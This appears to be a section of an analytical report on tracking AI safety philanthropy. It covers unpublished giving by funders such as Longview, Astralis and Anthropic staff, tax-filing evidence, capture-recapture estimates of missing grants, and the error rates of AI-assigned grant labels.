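Kappa does not reveal this problem, because it gives a $10,000 grant and a $160 million grant the same weight. Researchers should report both the share of grants and the share of dollars on which the coders agree. Both coders should review the largest grants again, and the researchers should show how the total changes if a disputed grant moves to another category.

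Counting far-UVC or secure-hardware grants is still useful as a rough indication of how many teams a donor supports, even if one large grant accounts for most of the money. Coefficient's lists are less useful for this because they contain combined entries.

### Labels made by AI

AI systems can classify thousands of grants quickly, apply the same written instructions to each and give a short reason for every choice. They can also search long project descriptions for details a person might miss. A person would need weeks to read every record in Manifund's Trace database, so its AI-made labels allow some comparisons that would otherwise take too long.

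When few grants are defensive, a tagger with a low error rate can still mislabel many others as defensive. Suppose 100 of 2,000 grants are defensive, and an AI tagger classifies 95 percent of both the defensive and the other grants correctly. It finds 95 of the defensive grants but also marks 95 of the other 1,900 as defensive, so half of the grants in its defensive category do not belong there.

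The errors may also follow a pattern. A model might label every grant that mentions "security" as defensive, or every Balvi grant as biosecurity. Running the same model twice would probably repeat such mistakes, and two different models could share them because they were trained on similar text. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence that a label is correct than agreement between people who worked separately from clear rules.

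Missing information is a harder limit because many of Coefficient's recent grants have no summary, so a model may have little more than a title and the recipient's name. It can guess from the recipient's other work, but a confident label would make the guess look like information from the funder. The database should keep the original description beside the AI label and allow "unclear" as a label.

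Reviewers can focus on the grants where a wrong label would change the totals most. They might check every grant above $5 million and a random sample of the smaller ones. If 6 of 100 sampled grants have the wrong label, they can estimate an error rate of about 6 percent for the smaller grants. They should also check how many dollars the errors involve and whether most of them favour the same category, since errors that do won't cancel out in the total.

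## Private and unpublished giving

Nobody can classify a grant they don't know about. Some donors publish nothing, others publish a yearly total but no list of grants, and outsiders know a few of the field's larger funders mainly from their job advertisements.

### Why gifts go unseen

A US private foundation must name its grant recipients every year on its Form 990-PF, but a limited liability company (LLC) that gives money away files no such return. Anthropic chose an LLC for its Public Benefit Fund, to which it committed 5 percent of its shares in October 2026. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), it wanted flexibility because the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly. Because the fund is an LLC, outsiders may see only the grants that Anthropic announces or has to report to shareholders.

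A charity that runs donor-advised funds reports how much it paid each recipient, but not whose account the money came from. If its tax return shows $2 million for an AI safety group, one person might have given all of it, or forty people might have given $50,000 each.

British not-for-profit companies file yearly accounts but don't have to name each grant in them, and Swiss foundations generally don't have to publish accounts. A cryptocurrency gift from an unlabelled wallet is public, but the record doesn't name the donor.

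Recipients may also ask a funder not to publish a grant, for example if they work in a hostile country or advise politicians who dislike the donor. Coefficient leaves a few grants unpublished for reasons like these.

### Longview and Astralis

Longview Philanthropy mostly advises donors, so much of the money it "directs" never passes through its own accounts. It consists of a British not-for-profit company and a separate American charity. The American charity awarded only about $455,000 in 2024, in five grants, according to Impala's funder profile *Longview Philanthropy USA Inc*. Kindora's profile of the same name mentions $219,000 for the research group Rethink Priorities to improve AI governance in Europe. A staff member said that the total directed by Longview as a whole more than doubled in 2025, which suggests that it was up to about $30 million in 2024. If that is right, the American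 charity's tax return would cover about 2 percent of the 2024 money.

Longview Philanthropy has reported three totals for 2025. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* reports over $50 million for more than 50 projects, the staff member's post over $60 million, and an August 2026 job advertisement over $75 million. The lowest figure may date from before the end of the year. The highest covers all of Longview's causes, including nuclear weapons, so it is too high for AI safety alone. Manifund uses $60 million, a reasonable middle figure.

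On the withdrawn hiring page, Longview gave a $200 million target for 2026 and said that this would make it the second-largest funder in its field. In the August advertisement, it said only that 2026 would be "substantially bigger" than 2025. The removal of an old recruitment page is weak evidence that the target changed, and even an unchanged target would not be evidence of payments.

Longview's giving may become harder to follow. It is closing the Emerging Challenges Fund, which has about 2,000 donors. Longview's private funds accept gifts above $100,000, and its advisory service is for people who give at least $1 million a year. Its Frontier AI Fund supported 18 organizations in its first nine months, but Longview has not published a full breakdown of the money it directs.

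Longview's clients count as effective-altruist funders under the purpose rule because they take advice from an organization with roots in the movement. The movement's largest donors pay for some of that advice. Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy General Support October 2024* (2024) records a $15.2 million grant for Longview's operating costs. Adding that grant to the money Longview directs would not count a dollar twice, since the grant pays for staff and the directed money goes to projects. However, a grant that Coefficient and Longview both recommended to the same outside donor would be counted twice if both organizations' totals included it.

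The Astralis Foundation publishes no totals on its website, and its job advertisements are the best record of its size. An early one, Escape the City's *Astralis Foundation*, forecast $15 million to $45 million in the first year and described "a major European philanthropist" as leading the effort. Astralis later reported that it had raised and deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months, or about $20 million a year, which is near the bottom of the forecast. If those 18 months included all of 2025, the figure missing for Astralis in Manifund's table would be roughly $20 million at that rate.

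Astralis Foundation's *AI Governance Fund Lead*, another job advertisement, defined success as tripling the money raised and deployed in the following year. Tripling $20 million gives $60 million, the amount Astralis said it had "mobilized" by August 2026. The plan to reach $100 million by December therefore looks more plausible than the early forecast suggests.

Astralis says that no single donor now dominates its pooled funds. It has not published its donors' names or how much each gave, so outsiders can't check whether some of these donors also give through Longview.

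### The Tactical Opportunities Fund and Lightcone Commons

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has about one full-time employee, and its website showed only a "Coming Soon" notice in November 2026. Manifund's figures for the fund's giving in 2025 and 2026 add up to $55 million, but the fund says only that it has raised more than $30 million. The total raised could be higher, since the fund says "more than" and its statement may be out of date. The $40 million estimate for 2026 could be right if one or two large donors joined that year. Until the fund confirms this, $40 million is better treated as a high estimate than as a central one.

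Lightcone Commons was more open about its donors when it launched than it is now. Oliver Habryka, who announced it in July 2026, gave a tentative list for the first round:

| Donor | Tentative contribution |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million, if others gave $10 million |
| Dustin Moskovitz | About $5 million |
| First anonymous donor | At least $3 million |
| Second anonymous donor | At least $2 million |
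| Long-Term Future Fund | About $2 million |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | About $2 million |
| Two named individuals | About $0.3 million |

The anonymous donors accounted for about a fifth of this $24 million. By November the platform expected to grant about $45 million, and its website no longer mentioned the anonymous donors. They may have withdrawn, or the website may list only people who agreed to be named. If they stayed and gave their minimum amounts, they supplied 11 percent of the $45 million. If they or other unnamed people also supplied the extra $21 million, the anonymous share was 58 percent. The extra money could equally have come from Tallinn and Moskovitz, two of the best-known donors in the field, increasing their own gifts.

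The anonymous gifts probably count as effective altruist giving, because the donors chose a platform that relies on evaluators from that community. However, a crypto donor with d/acc views could use the same platform.

### Staff of AI companies

The largest pool of unpublished money belongs to Anthropic employees. The company went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and it matches shares that employees pledge to charity. Longer-serving staff get three shares for each one they pledge, and newer staff get one. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports from the company's filings that about half of the staff take part. It also cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would draw about $53 billion in matching shares at $95 each.

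Anthropic has 5,300 employees (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). If half of them pledged $23 billion in total, the average pledge is close to $9 million. The typical pledge is probably much smaller, since early employees hold far more stock than recent recruits.

Hardly any of this belongs in a total for 2026. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Even then, shares may stay in donor-advised funds for years because no rule sets a minimum yearly payout. Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, one of the companies that manage these accounts for Anthropic staff, told Pollard that he expects younger donors to give quickly. Daffy would benefit if they chose donor-advised funds, but Nash also sees how its customers behave.

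Some staff had cash earlier, because Anthropic opened an offer in February 2026 that let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares, as Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported. They could already have given some of the proceeds to AI safety groups, directly or through advisers, without the gifts appearing on any list.

American campaigns must report the donations they receive, so thousands of dollars in political gifts can be easier to trace than millions given to charity. Transformer counted $401,250 from Anthropic employees to four politicians' campaigns, but that total is weak evidence of how much they give to charity.

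Anthropic's seven co-founders have separately pledged 80 percent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price. The company's filing calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the timing or the recipients. Many effective altruists expect a large share of the staff money to go to AI safety. Several founders and early employees have signed a pledge, associated with the movement, to give at least 10 percent of their income. But effective altruists also give to global health and animal welfare, and some employees have no tie to the movement.

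The forecasts matter for later years because the pledged and matched shares are worth $76 billion at $95 each. As a rough calculation, if donors paid out 5 percent a year and a fifth of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $760 million annually, more than twice what Coefficient committed in 2025. At the 23 November closing price of $87.64, it would receive about $700 million. Both percentages are invented, and changing either would alter the result far more than that week's change in the share price did.

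Recipients' rules may redirect some of the money. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies, their executives and people it works with on major risk decisions. Astralis takes nothing from major AI companies or their employees, so it is unlikely to receive these gifts, although Transformer named it as a probable recipient. Longview and Coefficient are likelier channels. Coefficient is Transformer's main funder, which the article discloses.

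Anthropic's accounts could also mislead someone looking for a yearly total. Weinberg's *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* described a large non-cash expense related to charitable giving that Anthropic reported to prospective investors. Such an expense records the cost of shares to the company and does not show that a research group has received any money.

Moskovitz and Tuna also indirectly hold an unpublished stake in Anthropic. They invested in the company early, and Pollard reported, citing their spokesperson's statement to the New York Times, that in 2025 they moved their shares to a nonprofit they have not named. Even one thousandth of Anthropic would have been worth about $1.5 billion at the offering. The money will count as AI safety giving only if the nonprofit makes grants in that field. If those grants go through Coefficient, Coefficient's totals will already include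 them.

### What tax filings can recover

Form 990 returns show some of what funders leave off their websites, but only after a long delay. A nonprofit that uses the calendar year has to file by mid-May of the next year and can get an automatic extension to mid-November, and publication takes longer still. A grant paid in January 2025 might therefore not become public for almost two years, and a complete picture of giving in 2026 is unlikely before 2028.

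The return also shows more about recipients than about donors. A public charity names the recipients of its larger American grants, but usually gives only the region for grants abroad. It reports its major donors to the tax authority and removes their names from the public copy. Private foundations have to name both their donors and their grant recipients. If the nonprofit that holds Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic shares is a private foundation, its return should eventually show the gift and who made it. If it is a public charity, the return may show a very large contribution without naming the donor.

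The Future of Life Institute's filings provide an example of tracing money between related organizations. Three years of spending at its 2024 rate would use only about $51 million of its 2021 revenue, but its 2024 tax return showed almost none of the rest. That leaves about $490 million to explain, less any investment losses.

The schedules attached to the tax returns, unlike total revenue and assets, can show where the money went. The obvious recipient to check is the Future of Life Foundation, a sister nonprofit that helps start new organizations. An analyst would look for transfers to the foundation in the institute's lists of grants and related organizations, then for the same amounts as revenue on the foundation's own return. A match would show that the money stayed among related organizations. Counting such a transfer as a grant could add hundreds of millions of dollars to one year's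 AI safety total before any outside project received money, and counting the foundation's later grants would add the same money again.

The check also applies to the $26.7 million that the institute gave to charitable organizations in 2025. Any part that went to a sister organization should count only when that organization passes it on to a working group.

### What recipients reveal

A recipient may announce a grant before its funder does. Lightcone Commons had published no results from its first round by the start of November, but the forecasting company Manifold Markets announced that the platform's funders had decided to give it $275,000, or 0.6 percent of the expected $45 million. If enough recipients did the same, outsiders could reconstruct much of the round from their announcements.

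Announcements that combine several funders are harder to use. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names five principal supporters for 2025 without giving an amount for any of them:

- Coefficient Giving
- Schmidt Sciences
- the Survival and Flourishing Fund
- the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University
- the AI Safety Fund run by the Frontier Model Forum

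Other lists help narrow down each funder's share. Schmidt Sciences gave its 27 projects an average of about $370,000, and the AI Safety Fund gave its 11 recipients an average of at least $450,000. SFF's matching pledge to FAR.AI was worth up to $719,000. If FAR.AI received an average award from each of the first two funders and the whole matching pledge, the three supplied about $1.5 million. More than $28 million would then have come from Coefficient, the Georgetown centre, donors the announcement does not name, or above-average awards from Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Fund. Coefficient is the most likely source of most of it, but these figures alone are not enough to confirm that.

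FAR.AI's hiring plans suggest that the commitments cover more than one year. It intended to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30. At a guess of $500,000 a year per researcher, including computing, events and other staff, 30 researchers would cost $15 million a year, so $30 million would last two years.

BlueDot has raised $71 million, including $25.6 million from Coefficient's published three-year grant. Some of the remaining $45.4 million may also come from Coefficient, which has not published the size of the grant that came with its career programme. The remainder is therefore not necessarily evidence of large hidden donors.

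Subtracting published grants from a recipient's income works best with its tax return, which separates contributions from other income, though accounting rules can still distort the result. Suppose a research group reports $20 million in contributions for 2025, and public lists show a $9 million three-year grant and a $2 million matching pledge. Subtracting both leaves $9 million from unknown donors. Under American accounting rules, a recipient generally records an unconditional multiyear promise in full when the donor makes it, but a conditional pledge only when the recipient meets the condition. If the group had not yet met the matching condition, its revenue did not include the $2 million, and the unknown amount is $11 million. If the donor had also promised the three-year grant in December 2024, the $9 million was in the previous year's revenue, and the full $20 million came from unknown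 donors.

### Estimating the number of missing grants

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. The same method, called capture–recapture, can estimate how many grants are missing from two lists. If the lists contain *n*₁ and *n*₂ grants, and *m* grants appear on both, the estimated total is:

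*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Suppose one list has 60 grants, another has 40, and 24 appear on both. The first list contains 24 of the second list's 40 grants, or 60 percent. If it also contains 60 percent of all grants, the total is 60 × 40 / 24 = 100. Together, the lists contain 60 + 40 − 24 = 76 different grants, so an estimated 24 are on neither.

For lists of this size, a standard approximation gives this estimate a 95 percent interval of roughly 80 to 118. The interval accounts for chance in which grants appeared on each list, but not for errors in the method's assumptions.

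The main assumption is that appearing on one list does not make a grant more likely to appear on the other. Grant lists violate this assumption because a large award to a well-known American nonprofit is likely to appear in a funder's database, a tax return and a press release, while a small award to someone abroad may appear in none of them. Trace also copies funders' own lists, so comparing it with one of those lists would mostly measure how well Trace copied that list. Both problems make the overlap too large and the estimated total too small.

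Deliberate secrecy is the extreme case. Suppose donors made 100 grants that they never disclosed, in addition to the 100 in the example. The two lists would still have 60 and 40 grants, with 24 on both, so the formula would still give 100, half the true number.

Dependence between the lists can also make the estimate too high. If one list covers mainly American recipients and the other mainly European ones, few grants will appear on both. Missed matches have the same effect. If an analyst missed 6 of the 24 matches because the lists gave different amounts or names for the same grant, the estimate would rise to 60 × 40 / 18, or about 133. For grant lists drawn from public sources, underestimation is probably the stronger bias, because so many of them rely on the same announcements.

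The total value of the estimated 24 missing grants depends on their size. If the 76 known grants were worth $152 million, they averaged $2 million, and 24 more at that average would add $48 million. If the missing grants were all $50,000, they would add only $1.2 million. If one were the size of Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution, it would be worth more than all 76 known grants combined. Estimating the number of missing small, medium and large grants separately would help, though there may be too few large grants for a reliable estimate.

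### Which side loses more

Effective altruist funders almost certainly give more unpublished money, in dollar terms, than d/acc-aligned donors. Longview and Astralis alone may direct $300 million in 2026, and by autumn Coefficient had left at least $240 million of known grants off its 2026 list. The d/acc side has no documented equivalent. The largest gap in its public record is spending by Balvi and Kanro, followed by any gifts Buterin made through exchanges and gifts from anonymous crypto donors.

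Counting only public grants, though, may leave out more d/acc giving relative to what is visible. Suppose one group visibly gives $400 million and the other $10 million, and unpublished gifts add $100 million and $20 million respectively. Including those gifts widens the gap from $390 million to $470 million but lowers the ratio from 40 to 1 to about 17 to 1. A comparison based only on public grants could therefore understate the dollar gap and overstate the ratio.

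These funders' totals are uncertain, so this section gives ranges. The low figures below use the smallest credible published amount, and the high figures use plans or outside estimates. Longview's figures include some work outside AI safety.

| Funder | 2025, low | 2025, high | 2026, low | 2026, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longview | $50 million | $75 million | $75 million | $200 million |
| Astralis | No yearly figure | $20 million | $60 million | $100 million |
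| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $1.8 million | $15 million | $2.8 million | $40 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $0 | $24 million | $45 million |
| Sum | $52 million | $110 million | $162 million | $385 million |

The range for 2026 spans $223 million, about 15 times the highest yearly value of Buterin's allocation. The sums may also count some gifts twice. Lightcone's row includes money from Tallinn and Moskovitz, so a total that already includes those gifts has to exclude them from Lightcone's row.

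A strict lower bound would include only grants that a funder or recipient has confirmed, each counted once. It would put Astralis's 2025 giving at zero, which is certainly too low. An upper bound has to allow for money that nobody has itemized. The best limit is often the amount a funder had to spend, though this gives no limit for unknown donors. Balvi and Kanro had received about $200 million by 2023, and three known Balvi grants account for $26.9 million of it. Excluding investment returns and later gifts, their other grants could total at most about $173 million, even if all were paid in one year.

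When two groups' giving is known only as ranges, the ratio between them is smallest if the first group gave its low figure and the second its high figure, and largest in the opposite case. If one group gave $300 million to $500 million and the other gave $5 million to $50 million, the ratio is between 6 to 1 (300 / 50) and 100 to 1 (500 / 5). Dividing low by low and high by high would put the ratio between 10 to 1 and 60 to 1, a range that is much too narrow for the evidence.
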